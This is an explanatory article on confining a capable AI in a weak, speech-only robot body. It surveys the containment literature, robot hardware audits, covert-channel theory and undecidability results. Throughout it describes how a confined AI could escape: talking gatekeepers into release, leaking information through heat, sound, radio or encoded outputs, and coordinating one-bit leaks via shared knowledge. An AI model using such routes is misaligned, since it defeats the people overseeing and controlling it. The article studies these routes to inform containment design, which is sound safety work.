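# Confining a capable AI to a small body that can only talk, and why this is thought inadequate

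## The proposal to confine an AI to a small body that can only talk

AI containment is the practice of keeping an AI system from affecting or informing the world except in ways its keepers allow. Many writers call it boxing or confinement, and the guidelines for building such containers by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) use the three terms interchangeably. Containment matters most for a capable AI, one that matches or exceeds skilled people at planning, persuasion and technical work. Restricting such a system's actions is one response to being unsure what it will try to do.

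One version of the proposal gives the AI a small, weak body, such as a tabletop robot with a microphone, a loudspeaker and no network connection. Inside the robot runs a language model with 70 billion weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At two bytes each, the weights fill about 140 gigabytes, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. The robot can roll about the table and turn its head, but it is light enough for a child to pick up, and someone across the room can stop or steer it by remote control. Its only use is to answer questions aloud.

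This example robot combines three measures. The AI can move and sense only through a restricted body, a small, weak machine, so it cannot injure anyone, open a door or build anything. Remote control lets people stop the body or turn it away when it does something they dislike. Speech-only output keeps the AI from sending data or commands to other machines, so it can bring things about only through a person who hears it and chooses to act. A person who talks to a confined AI and could release it or act for it is called a gatekeeper.

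"Remote control" can mean two arrangements that differ considerably in safety. The AI may run inside the body while people operate or override the body from a distance, or it may run on a computer elsewhere and drive the body over a remote link. In the first case, locking the robot in a cupboard also locks up the AI. In the second, the AI remains outside the cupboard, and a stop button on the body halts the motors but leaves the AI running. People therefore need to guard the computer, however weak the body may be. The link is also a standing data connection to that computer, and restricting the AI to speech was supposed to avoid such connections.

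### Channels, gaps and leaks

A channel is any route by which information can pass into or out of a system. The robot's microphone and loudspeaker are channels that its designers built in on purpose. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* calls such channels legitimate.

A side channel reveals information as a by-product of how something works, as when steam on a kitchen window shows a passer-by that somebody is cooking. A covert channel is a route not meant for communication that someone deliberately uses for it, as when two neighbours agree that a flowerpot on the sill means "come round". The same physical route can be either, depending on whether anybody is using it to send a message. This is why by-products nobody minds in an ordinary appliance get attention once the appliance contains something that can plan.

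An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and other computers. It doesn't stop the machine from giving off heat and noise. Exfiltration means getting information, or the AI itself, out of the place where it is confined. The example robot's weights take up 140 billion bytes, while a short message takes up a few dozen, so a route far too slow for the weights could be fast enough for a message.

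### From sealed laboratories to oracles

The three measures come from separate discussions, and no single founding text joins them. The earliest of the usual references, Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, is about manufacturing with molecular machines rather than AI. It proposed "sealed assembler labs" for testing microscopic devices that might copy themselves. Each lab would be about the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair. Concentric layers of sensors and diamond composite would surround the work space, along with a charge that would burn up the contents if anything pierced a layer from either side. Experimenters could get results out, but no device could leave.

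A barrier that lets information out but keeps devices in makes sense for molecular machines, since a report about a dangerous device is far less dangerous than the device. It works poorly for a capable AI, because the information going out is a large part of the worry. Drexler did not trust barriers to hold forever either. In the same chapter, he calls hiding behind a wall a brittle method and concludes that "no fixed wall will be proof against large-scale, organized malice".

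In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) interpreted Drexler as making the wider claim that people could restrain superhuman machines by rules or physical confinement, and examine and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". In his thought experiment, you are shut in your house with limited data access to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Ten years of your thinking would match about five minutes of theirs. Over some years of your time, Vinge thought, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

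The prisoner in this story can escape even if the house is perfectly solid, because the masters want advice, cannot examine it as fast as the prisoner composes it, and act on it anyway. The argument is therefore about using the output, and it would apply to a talking robot on a table as well as to a mind in a bunker. But it is an analogy, and its force depends on the prisoner thinking a million times faster than the masters. It does not show how long confinement would last against a system that thinks only ten times faster than its keepers, or one that is merely more persuasive than they are.

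The term "leakproof" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of a talk Chalmers gave that October, describes the method as creating AI in simulated worlds, with no "red pills" (exits, after the film *The Matrix*) and no external input, and going slowly. In a paper published the following year, Chalmers set out this ideal but withdrew most of it, for two reasons. Watching a simulated world lets information out, so one that leaked nothing could not be observed and would be pointless. And a sufficiently superior intelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly manage it. Chalmers still thought the approach worthwhile for observing early systems for a while before giving them any control over our world.

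People cite this work by Chalmers in support of confinement generally, but two parts of it count against the example robot. Chalmers wanted early AI kept out of physical bodies, since an embodied system competes with people for space and energy and can act on them directly. He thought limiting the body's strength would help somewhat, but that a simulated world would be better. He also worried about information leaking in, because a system that knows enough about human psychology can work out what would persuade its observers, even without a conversation. The example robot has a microphone, and its model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so the setup fails to keep such information out even before anyone asks the robot a question.

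Yampolskiy (2011) turned the ideal into a defined problem, the "artificial intelligence confinement problem", in *Leakproofing the singularity*, a reply to Chalmers that later work usually dates to 2012. He applied to AI a question that the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973: how to run a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. The paper offers no more than a protocol for a more secure environment, which might delay harm while people benefit from the system inside.

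A later paper, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), gives containment a compact mathematical form. Treat the AI as a machine *M* that turns strings of symbols into other strings, and mark some information as classified. Then *M* is contained if

- the way *M* carries out its computation neither encodes nor entails a leak of classified information, and
- for every input that *M* accepts, the output itself neither encodes nor entails such a leak.

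For the robot, the condition on computation covers heat, noise and everything else the hardware does while it works, and the condition on outputs covers what the robot says. A weak body and a remote stop button help meet neither condition, because they limit force and the definition concerns only information. Even building both flawlessly would therefore make no progress on the problem as theorists have defined it.

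Limiting an AI to speech most closely resembles work on "oracle" AI, a system that only answers questions. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only by text. A footnote describes something close to the talking robot. Some people hold that intelligence requires a body, and Armstrong replies that an embodied AI could be confined to a particular box and deal with the outside world only through questions. The main text would allow less than even a feeble robot body, since it would give the AI no manipulators and, ideally, little or no control over anything with moving parts.

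Researchers are still considering the oracle proposal. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses it alongside "Scientist AI", a design by the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Scientist AI combines a model for explaining data with a component for answering questions, and is supposed to have no goals of its own.

### Informal versions

The measures also recur outside the academic literature, usually one or two at a time. Elon Musk has said that Tesla intends its humanoid robot, Optimus, to be a machine that people "can run away from" and "most likely overpower", a remark quoted at the start of Yampolskiy's essay on containment. Of the proposed measures, this involves only the restricted body, and Optimus is full human size.

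joblack250, a hobbyist on the robot-building site Synthiam, built a small robot and kept the body separate from its artificial general intelligence, the hobbyist's term for the controlling software. The stated reason is that the separation makes it easier to keep control while the AI moves from a virtual world into the real one. It gets time to refine its ethics, as a child does, before it receives more autonomy and a stronger body. This resembles the order Chalmers suggested, with isolation first, then limited communication, then embodiment. It also treats the small body as a probation period, which asks much less of it than permanent confinement would. A few sentences on a project page are a statement of intent, though, and they contain no test of whether the separation gives any control.

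A more elaborate version appeared on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. Rahim, an independent researcher in Uganda, proposed putting a capable AI inside a simple game world on air-gapped 1980s hardware, with an 8-bit processor, kilobytes of memory, and a text chat window as the only interface. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under its rule against writing that leans on language models, so Rahim never got the criticism he or she had asked for. The proposal is appealing because it leaves out most of the channels through which an AI could escape, whereas most security work tries to secure such channels.

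The proposal has two problems. First, a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory would need about two million times as much to hold the example robot's weights. The model would have to run on a modern computer with the old machine as its terminal, and the modern computer would then be what needs containing. (Rahim's own list of open questions includes the minimum hardware that would still allow useful interaction.) Second, side channels are by-products of hardware, and an old chip uses power and gives off heat like any other. This undermines the post's argument that nobody can exploit a side channel "that was never built", and the proposal partly concedes the point by adding electromagnetic shielding. Neither problem affects the narrow text interface, which is simple enough that a formal proof about the characters it can carry looks realistic.

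### The case for physical limits

The best argument for confinement is that it doesn't depend on knowing how the AI will behave. Developers train a model toward behaviour they approve of and then test it, but neither step settles how it will behave in circumstances unlike the training and the tests. A robot whose motors cannot lift a latch stays in a latched room whether its goals are kind, hostile or incoherent. Armstrong prefers "dumb" precautions to clever ones because an AI might conceivably hack a very advanced electronic lock, but it "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs".

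An engineer can also inspect physical limits by weighing the body, measuring the strength of its motors, and opening the case to look for a radio. Nobody can reliably inspect 70 billion weights and tell what the model will try to do. Confinement measures can also be software. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) includes both a metal box that shields an AI's radio emissions and code that prevents the AI from moving objects, though the box is easier to check by looking.

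*Containment Verification* (2026) applies the argument to software. It distinguishes safety methods that act on the AI from those that act on the layer between the AI and everything else. Training from human feedback acts on the AI, and can at most ensure good behaviour in the range of situations it was designed for. Adversarial testing provides evidence only about the cases tried. A container can offer a stronger guarantee, because a proof can establish which actions the container will permit for any output from the AI. This guarantee requires no proof about the AI itself, so it holds even if training fails completely.

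This is a strong result for the actions it covers, which are those that pass through a defined software interface. But an interface that allows the AI to speak also allows it to say persuasive things.

Armstrong also argues that people would agree more readily on what makes an oracle safe. Libertarians, communists and environmentalists would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each would have to give it their own values, but they would all describe a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The oracle's specification is therefore far shorter, and presumably easier to get right. It may be incomplete, though, because, as Armstrong acknowledges, a long series of accurate answers can still push people in one direction.

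Supporters do not have to claim that the box is perfect. According to Armstrong, a well-designed box leaves social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) as the only way out, and reducing many dangers to one is useful. A box also provides a place to run tests. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, point out that a prudent team will want to test a human-level system before using it, and that the testing may itself be unsafe, because some kinds of goals give a system reason to tamper with its test environment or copy itself. They would therefore surround the test environment with several overlapping barriers.

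### What the evidence has to decide

A running computer gives off heat, sound and radio waves that can carry information, whether or not it has a network connection. Proposals tend to leave this problem to others. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), which describes a scheme that depends on keeping many superintelligent systems isolated, puts defences against electromagnetic, acoustic and thermal leakage outside its scope. How serious the omission is depends chiefly on how much information such emissions carry, how fast and how far, all of which people can measure.

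Speech is harder to measure, and it is the only output the proposal deliberately allows. Armstrong calls social engineering the most dangerous tool of an oracle, an AI restricted to answering questions. Critics often cite role-playing games in which a person acting as a confined AI talked a gatekeeper into releasing it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* notes that an oracle's advice can change the outcome it was meant to predict, so even an honest oracle acts on the world by answering questions.

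A confined AI might also find routes out that its designers didn't list, and inspectors can miss these because they find only what they think to look for. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a system in physically isolated hardware might still use that hardware to communicate. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes much further and reports a "general consensus" among researchers that nobody can maintain confinement successfully. It supports this with a passage from earlier work that relies on Chalmers, not with a survey of researchers. Records of how actual systems have behaved inside barriers would be better evidence on this point than anyone's impression of the consensus.

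The remaining objection is that confinement tight enough to be safe would leave the AI too limited to be worth using. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* observes that an AI allowed no knowledge of the real world cannot help with any real problem. Vinge similarly expected that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a plainly inferior machine, and that competition would favour unrestricted ones. Milder restrictions would also make the AI less useful. Armstrong suggests allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would considerably slow both an attempt at manipulation and a user's effort to learn how to treat a disease.

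## What existing robots show about small bodies and remote control

The proposal assumes that a capable AI will fit inside a small body. That depends mostly on memory, because a computer has to hold all of a model's weights to run it at a usable speed. Engineers often round each weight from two bytes to one, usually with little loss of quality, which halves what the example robot needs:

70 billion weights × 1 byte per weight = 70 gigabytes

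Using half a byte per weight would cut this to 35 gigabytes but reduce quality further. The robot also needs some memory for its operating system, its speech software and the conversation in progress.

The Jetson AGX Thor, a robot computer that the chipmaker NVIDIA put on general sale in August 2025, has enough memory to hold a large language model. It has 128 gigabytes in a box 24 centimetres long and draws between 40 and 130 watts. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) reports that it ran a 70-billion-weight model at 12.64 tokens (word fragments) a second while handling up to eight requests at once. A single conversation would probably be slower. The chip has to read every weight to produce a token, and it reads 273 gigabytes a second, so at one byte per weight it produces about four tokens a second unless engineers use shortcuts. People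 speak two or three words a second, so the robot could just about hold a conversation. But if the model wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the person asking would wait about 17 minutes.

Power is a tighter limit than memory. The TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled research robot, has a 26 watt-hour battery, which would run the Thor at full power for 12 minutes with the robot's wheels still. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, measured robot software on several computers and found that the larger on-board computers drained batteries up to 160% faster, even in bigger robots. A computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could not hold all the models a robot needs to map a room, plan and handle objects. A tabletop robot can avoid the battery limit by plugging into the wall, but it can then move only as far as its cable reaches.

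The market is also moving toward less memory. In July 2026 NVIDIA announced two cheaper robot computers, with 32 and 16 gigabytes of memory, and gave high memory prices as a reason to switch to them. They are due to go on sale in early 2027. Neither could hold the example robot's model, even at half a byte per weight. The humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots have already trimmed their software to move from 64 gigabytes to 32. NVIDIA's new model for running on the robot itself has only 4 billion weights.

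Google DeepMind offers a robot model that needs no network, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as turning images and instructions into movement. A separate model, which Google provides through its online services, does the planning and talks to people. Under the confinement proposal, the model that plans and talks would have to run inside the body, since it is the one worth confining.

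The strongest models are much too big to fit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, one of the best models that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 22 Thor computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models. A tabletop robot built in 2026 can hold a fluent and useful model, but not one of the strongest. This could change fairly quickly, because developers keep getting more ability out of a given number of weights.

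### On board or at the other end of a link

Designers therefore have to choose where the AI runs. An AI that runs on board doesn't need a data link to a distant computer, but it has to be smaller and slower. One that runs elsewhere can be any size, but it needs a link, and the body no longer confines it.

There are ordinary engineering reasons to run a robot's AI on a remote server instead of on the robot. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compared a Thor computer on the robot with a nearby server reached over Wi-Fi. The server answered up to about three times faster, even including network delay. The paper also cites earlier work in which running the AI on board cut battery life by up to about 45%. One server can run several robots, which saves money but also means that the weakness of any single body doesn't limit the AI.

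Remote control can also make a robot less accurate. Pohland and colleagues found that a few tens of milliseconds of extra delay lowered a robot's accuracy at handling objects by more than 10%, and compressing its camera images lowered it by nearly 20%. These losses apply to robots that grasp things. A robot that only talks can tolerate a half-second pause, so its keepers could give it a slow, low-bandwidth link with little effect on its performance.

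Keepers can also cut the link or record everything that crosses it, and a log at their end is harder for the AI to alter than one stored on the robot. These are advantages over sealing the AI in a body. But the computer running the AI still needs guarding. If the keepers seal that computer as well, the sealed computer confines the AI and the robot only relays its speech.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for the safety of robots and other physical AI, argue that a body can make an AI harder to sandbox and shut down. They are mainly thinking of large fleets, where switching robots off might require visits to many warehouses and homes, and of robots dexterous enough to remove their own safety devices. Little of this applies to a single robot with no hands that sits on a table. Their point that a permanent connection for control and updates is itself a security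 risk does apply, though they offer it as an argument, without measurements.

### Three robots run by language models

The next three robots show how much access an AI can have even when its body can do very little. Nobody built them to confine an AI that was trying to escape, so the lack of reported escapes isn't evidence that a small body can confine one.

*A Paragraph is All It Takes* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot dog that the company OpenMind built on a commercial body, the Unitree Go2. Four language models ran it by sending each other plain English sentences. One model described the camera images, another program transcribed speech, and a third component joined the results into a message with parts beginning "You see" and "You heard this". About once a second, a model on a remote server read the message and chose the dog's actions and speech. The messages averaged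 around 40 bits a second, far too slow to copy out a large model's weights in any useful time.

That was enough for the dog to approach strangers, bark, and ask whether it could sniff things. People could read every message as it passed, which helped when the dog began turning toward obstacles it should have avoided. When asked why, the model answered, in character as a dog, that it wanted to smell the dangerous object. The team fixed this by adding context, for example that a nearby human looked scared.

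This is the most encouraging of the three projects for containment, because it shows that a link can be very narrow and readable without making the robot useless. But the report gives only interim observations, with no success rates or comparisons. Readable messages also show only what the models send one another, not how each model produces them, and a model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong. Zhong and colleagues note that models can develop a private language when nobody requires them to use a human one. The team stored the dog's rules on a public blockchain so that nobody could secretly change them. These rules strongly influenced the models but did not determine their output.

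Clarke's *I Gave an AI a Body* describes an even weaker body, a table-sized display at the MIT Media Lab made of 900 pins that rise and fall. It cannot travel or grip anything. Clarke connected it to a small desktop computer running an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and asked the agent to discover who it was through this form. The agent wrote and compiled its own program, which made the pins rise and fall slowly, like breathing. New requests took 30 to 45 seconds, and the model spent most of that time working out what to do. The agent then proposed a set of ready-made gestures that it could call up faster.

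The agent could write and run code on the display's hardware, and it exchanged messages with Clarke through a terminal and the messaging service Telegram. Anthropic does not distribute Claude's weights, so the model itself ran elsewhere. Later the project added a webcam, speech recognition and a clone of the agent on a remote server, which keeps the agent present when the display is off. The project intended all of this, so it was not an escape, but it shows that the pins' weakness did little to limit the software controlling them.

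Clarke also thinks that an AI with a body "stops feeling like software". If so, a small body might make a gatekeeper more sympathetic to the AI inside, which would work against the proposal. The only evidence so far is Clarke's own impression and the public response to some popular videos. There has not yet been a controlled study of how people respond to the gestures.

In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. They were split at random into two teams of four, and only one team had access to Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished. The experiment was small, with only two teams and a single day of work. At one point, the team with Claude told its dog to move at one metre a second for five seconds,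 although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off before it did any damage.

The accident is the strongest evidence in these projects for giving an AI a weak body, because a person could stop the robot dog by hand when its program was wrong. But a human arithmetic error caused the accident, and the AI was not inside the dog.

In *Project Fetch*, a follow-up with most of the people removed, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, attempt most of the same programming tasks through a laptop plugged into the robot dog. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. The model still could not fetch the ball, because it could not nudge the ball with enough control.

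An AI outside an unfamiliar robot can therefore learn to operate it in minutes, at least for simple tasks and once somebody has connected the two. The researcher only had to connect the laptop, enter the first prompt and approve commands. That approval is a form of remote control, but it may have been a weak one. The model wrote 1,045 lines of code. If that is the count for one run of all five tasks, which took about 12 minutes, the researcher would have had to read nearly 90 lines a minute to check them. The experiment measured speed and success and didn't test whether the researcher would have noticed a harmful command.

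Poor control of movement may not limit an AI for long either, because people can give it ready-made movements. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT Astra a library of skills for a Unitree G1 humanoid, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The model chose which skill to use and when. In a kitchen it had not seen before, and with no extra training for it, the robot explored, put away coffee bags and fetched medicine from a drawer.

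### Data connections in robots on sale

The most detailed recent audits of a commercial robot also examined the G1. According to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), it connects to outside servers within seconds of starting up and sends them data about its condition and surroundings without telling the user. The same connection brings in updates and commands. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that the data goes out every 300 seconds. They also found that an AI agent installed on the robot could use it to prepare attacks on other computers, including the manufacturer's. Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot security company, which has a commercial interest in alarming results. Even so, the paper calls the G1's security design the most mature its authors had seen in commercial robotics.

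Cheaper machines can be less secure. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a separate audit of consumer robots, found nine vulnerabilities in a robot lawnmower, four of them critical. Anyone who could connect to the mower could take full control without a password. The mower sent its position every 30 seconds and operating data every five seconds. It also had its own mobile-network modem, so blocking it on the home network would not have disconnected it.

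*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of remotely operated four-legged robots, found large differences in security between manufacturers. It reports flaws affecting Unitree's whole fleet and describes the G1 findings as relevant to the Go2 line, which includes OpenMind's dog. The survey found no published independent audit of another commercial platform, so nobody outside that company can say whether its robots are more secure.

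These manufacturers weren't trying to build a container, and a team that was would presumably take more care, but if it started from commercial parts, it would also get any network connections built into them. The Thor developer kit, the most obvious computer for the example robot, comes with a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module installed. Switching the module off in software would leave the radio in place, so the team would have to remove it and then check the rest of the body for anything like the lawnmower's modem.

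The remote control is harder to remove, because the proposal depends on it. A robot that someone can steer from across the room has a receiver, even if its designers describe it as having no network connection. If the receiver is as poorly protected as the lawnmower's controls, a stranger could drive the robot as easily as its keepers can. A simple receiver that only cuts power to the motors, with no connection to the AI's computer, would avoid most of this risk, but the keepers could then only stop the robot, not steer it.

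## What theory says about closing every channel

Removing a modem closes a known channel. To show that a box has no channels left, its designers would need a complete list of them, and computer scientists have doubted since the 1970s that anyone can write one. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) used an example that involves no AI to explain the difficulty.

When a customer pays to run somebody else's program on private data, the program needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to keep the data from the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the wrong results are evidence of that, but passing the data to its owner usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

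Suppose the customer blocks every file and message through which the service could report to its owner. The owner still has to receive a bill. Lecture notes from UNC, the University of North Carolina, give an example in which the work costs $100 and the client earns $53,000, so the service sends a bill for $100.53. The owner reads the income from the cents, while the client sees nothing odd. Lampson estimated that strict rules on the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but thought that reaching zero would take more far-reaching measures. (A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

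### Isolation or a smaller leak

The surest remedy is total isolation, which means a confined program may not call any other program. It must also retain no data between uses, or it could store one customer's data and pass it to the owner the next time the owner runs it. Lampson considered total isolation "quite impractical" because an ordinary program constantly requests memory and files from the operating system, and even those requests can carry information.

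A program isolated in this sense still returns its result to the customer. That is harmless if the owner is the only worry, but people confining a capable AI also worry about how its answers will affect the person who asked. To isolate the AI totally, they would therefore have to stop it from telling anyone anything.

A less drastic rule, which Lampson named masking, lets the customer decide everything that the program puts into a channel. Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate it from published prices, and the owner can only accept or refuse it. Somebody who asks the example robot how to treat a disease can't calculate the answer first, so masking the loudspeaker would remove the reason for having the robot. Masking suits by-products better, because keepers could in principle make the hardware behave the same way whatever the model is doing, though this may slow the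 machine down considerably.

Keepers can only mask a channel they know about. Lampson described the number of channels in an operating system as "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". Judging from experience rather than from a proof, he expected no rigorous way of finding them all in any system of even moderate complexity. His note lists six kinds of leak, which were all he had been able to think of.

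The cheaper remedy is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The US Department of Defense (1985) put numbers on this in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for judging computers that hold secrets. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three thresholds:

- A channel that can carry more than 100 bits a second has a "high" rate, and a system that contains one does not deserve to be called secure.
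- A channel that carries less than 1 bit a second is acceptable in most settings.
- If a channel might carry more than 1 bit in 10 seconds, administrators should be able to audit its use wherever possible.

The department based the upper figure on the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It accepted channels below 1 bit a second because some slow channels were so deeply built into a system's design that removing them could be expensive and slow the machine for legitimate users. Neither figure came from an estimate of the damage a leaked bit does. A channel just under the acceptable limit could carry about 10,800 bytes a day, or roughly 1,800 words of plain text. At that rate, leaking the example robot's 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 35,000 years.

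The robot's speech is also fast by this standard. Two or three words a second is roughly 100 to 140 bits a second as plain text. The guideline doesn't apply to speech, because it covers only channels that break a system's security policy, and the keepers can at least listen to what the robot says. But closing a hidden channel of 1 bit a second achieves little if the robot can say the same thing aloud to the same person.

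### How small a channel can get

Claude Shannon worked out the maximum rate of a noisy channel in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Engineers call the result the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

- C is the capacity in bits per second, the highest rate at which a sender can transmit while keeping errors as rare as anyone wishes.
- B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the range of frequencies that the channel carries.
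- S is the average power of the signal when it reaches the receiver.
- N is the average power of the noise in the same range of frequencies.
- log₂ of a number is the power of 2 that equals it, so log₂ 2 is 1 and log₂ 8 is 3.

The formula assumes steady random noise that is equally strong at every frequency in the range. Other kinds of noise give somewhat different capacities. A good enough code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below the capacity, but no code can do this at rates above it.

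In a channel with a bandwidth of 10,000 hertz, a signal as strong as the noise gives an S/N of 1 and a capacity of 10,000 × log₂ 2, or 10,000 bits a second. A signal with 1% of the noise's power gives a capacity of 10,000 × log₂ 1.01, or about 144 bits a second. The table continues to weaker signals and compares a 50-byte message with the robot's weights.

| Signal power compared with noise | Capacity (bits per second) | Time to send 50 bytes | Time to send the weights |
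|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10,000 | 0.04 seconds | 3.5 years |
| 1% | 144 | 3 seconds | 250 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 1.4 | 5 minutes | 25,000 years |
| One millionth | 0.014 | 8 hours | 2.5 million years |

A signal a hundred times weaker than the noise around it could therefore still exceed the Defense Department's threshold for a high rate. To get below 1 bit a second on this channel, keepers would have to hold the signal below about 1/14,000 of the noise. At such levels, capacity is proportional to signal power, so shielding that cuts the signal tenfold also cuts the capacity tenfold, but the capacity reaches zero only if no signal gets through. Lampson likewise said that, with suitable coding, a program's effects on the computer it runs on can carry information reliably however small they are, "provided they are not zero".

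Capacity is the most a channel can carry, and a real channel may carry less. To approach that limit, a sender needs long, elaborate codes, and a receiver has to know the code and measure the signal well. A processor's heat conveys no information if nobody is there to measure it. Keepers can also limit time. If they switch the robot off after an hour and wipe its memory, the weakest channel in the table has carried at most 52 bits, about six typed letters. Engineers have to measure S and N for a real robot's heat or sound, because the formula doesn't supply them.

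### When one bit is enough

As the table suggests, keepers can stop worrying about the weights leaking through a channel once it is slow enough. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this is not true of other secrets, because limiting how much information leaks need not limit the harm the leak does.

Suppose the pricing rule is hidden in an old proprietary program, so the customer can't calculate the bill and can only tell whether it looks plausible. The only remaining guarantee is that the bills can leak no more than the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills. That limit is reassuring if the service leaks arbitrary fragments, since ten random bits of a medical record are probably worthless.

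A strategic service would choose which bits to leak, since it can reason about which fact would do the most damage and how its owner will interpret a signal. If the service and its owner can both work out that the damaging fact is whether the customer has a certain diagnosis, the service doesn't have to transmit the question, only the answer, which takes one bit. Game theorists call a choice that stands out to both sides without discussion a Schelling point. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange town might both head for the main station. This kind of agreement uses none of the channel's capacity, because it comes from what both sides already know.

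Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Entropy here means the average number of bits needed to report the fact. It is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, but only about 0.08 bits for whether someone has a medical condition that affects one person in a hundred, since the answer is nearly always no. The entropy condition is very hard to meet when harm depends on a single fact, but easy when harm requires many bits. The example robot's weights are an extreme case of the latter, because a thief who gets a thousandth of them can't run the model.

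The requirement may also be too weak as stated. A yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely has one bit of entropy. A channel that carries half a bit about it is below that limit, yet could let the receiver guess correctly about 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter requirement, that the channel carry "almost no information" about the fact, which amounts to removing the channel.

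The keepers of a capable AI can't assume that it isn't a strategic sender, since they confined it because it can plan. They have a better chance of ruling out shared knowledge, because the argument needs a cooperating receiver and a robot with no accomplice has nobody to coordinate with. But if other AI systems can observe the robot, it is hard to guarantee that it has no accomplice. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models, left to coordinate, reliably settled on the same salient choices.

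The note argues about what guarantees mean and reports no experiment on a confined system. Its author also acknowledges that earlier research on information flow already valued leaks by their usefulness to an adversary. Still, the logic is sound, and it applies even to very strict versions of the speech-only rule. Armstrong's three permitted answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, each, which is a tiny fraction of what ordinary speech carries but more than one bit.

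### The proof that no checker can be right about every program

If keepers can't close every channel, they might inspect the AI's program and run it only if it is harmless. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general procedure can make this check. The paper defines a checker, Harm(R, D), that takes a program R and its input D, which can include the state of the world. The checker must always finish and correctly answer whether running R on D will harm people.

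The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the program's own code, then loops forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "loops", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

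Alfonseca and colleagues then reason as follows:

1. Assume that Harm exists and is right about every program.
2. Take any program T with input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is a pure computation with no access to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if T stops, and not otherwise.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
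5. Harm has now solved the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and perform at least one harmful operation. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Since no algorithm can make that prediction in every case, they conclude that containment can't be computed either.

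The difficulty can arise in a program of a few lines. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines one that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but it was still unproved when the paper appeared in November 2026. Anybody who certifies the program as safe has to prove the conjecture first. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps and it did nothing wrong, but that doesn't show that later steps would be safe.

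### How far the proof reaches

The theorem doesn't show that any particular box will fail, because it is about a checker that must be right about every possible program, and a robot's keepers need to know about only one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers routinely predict some of what their programs will do, and have formally verified an operating system.

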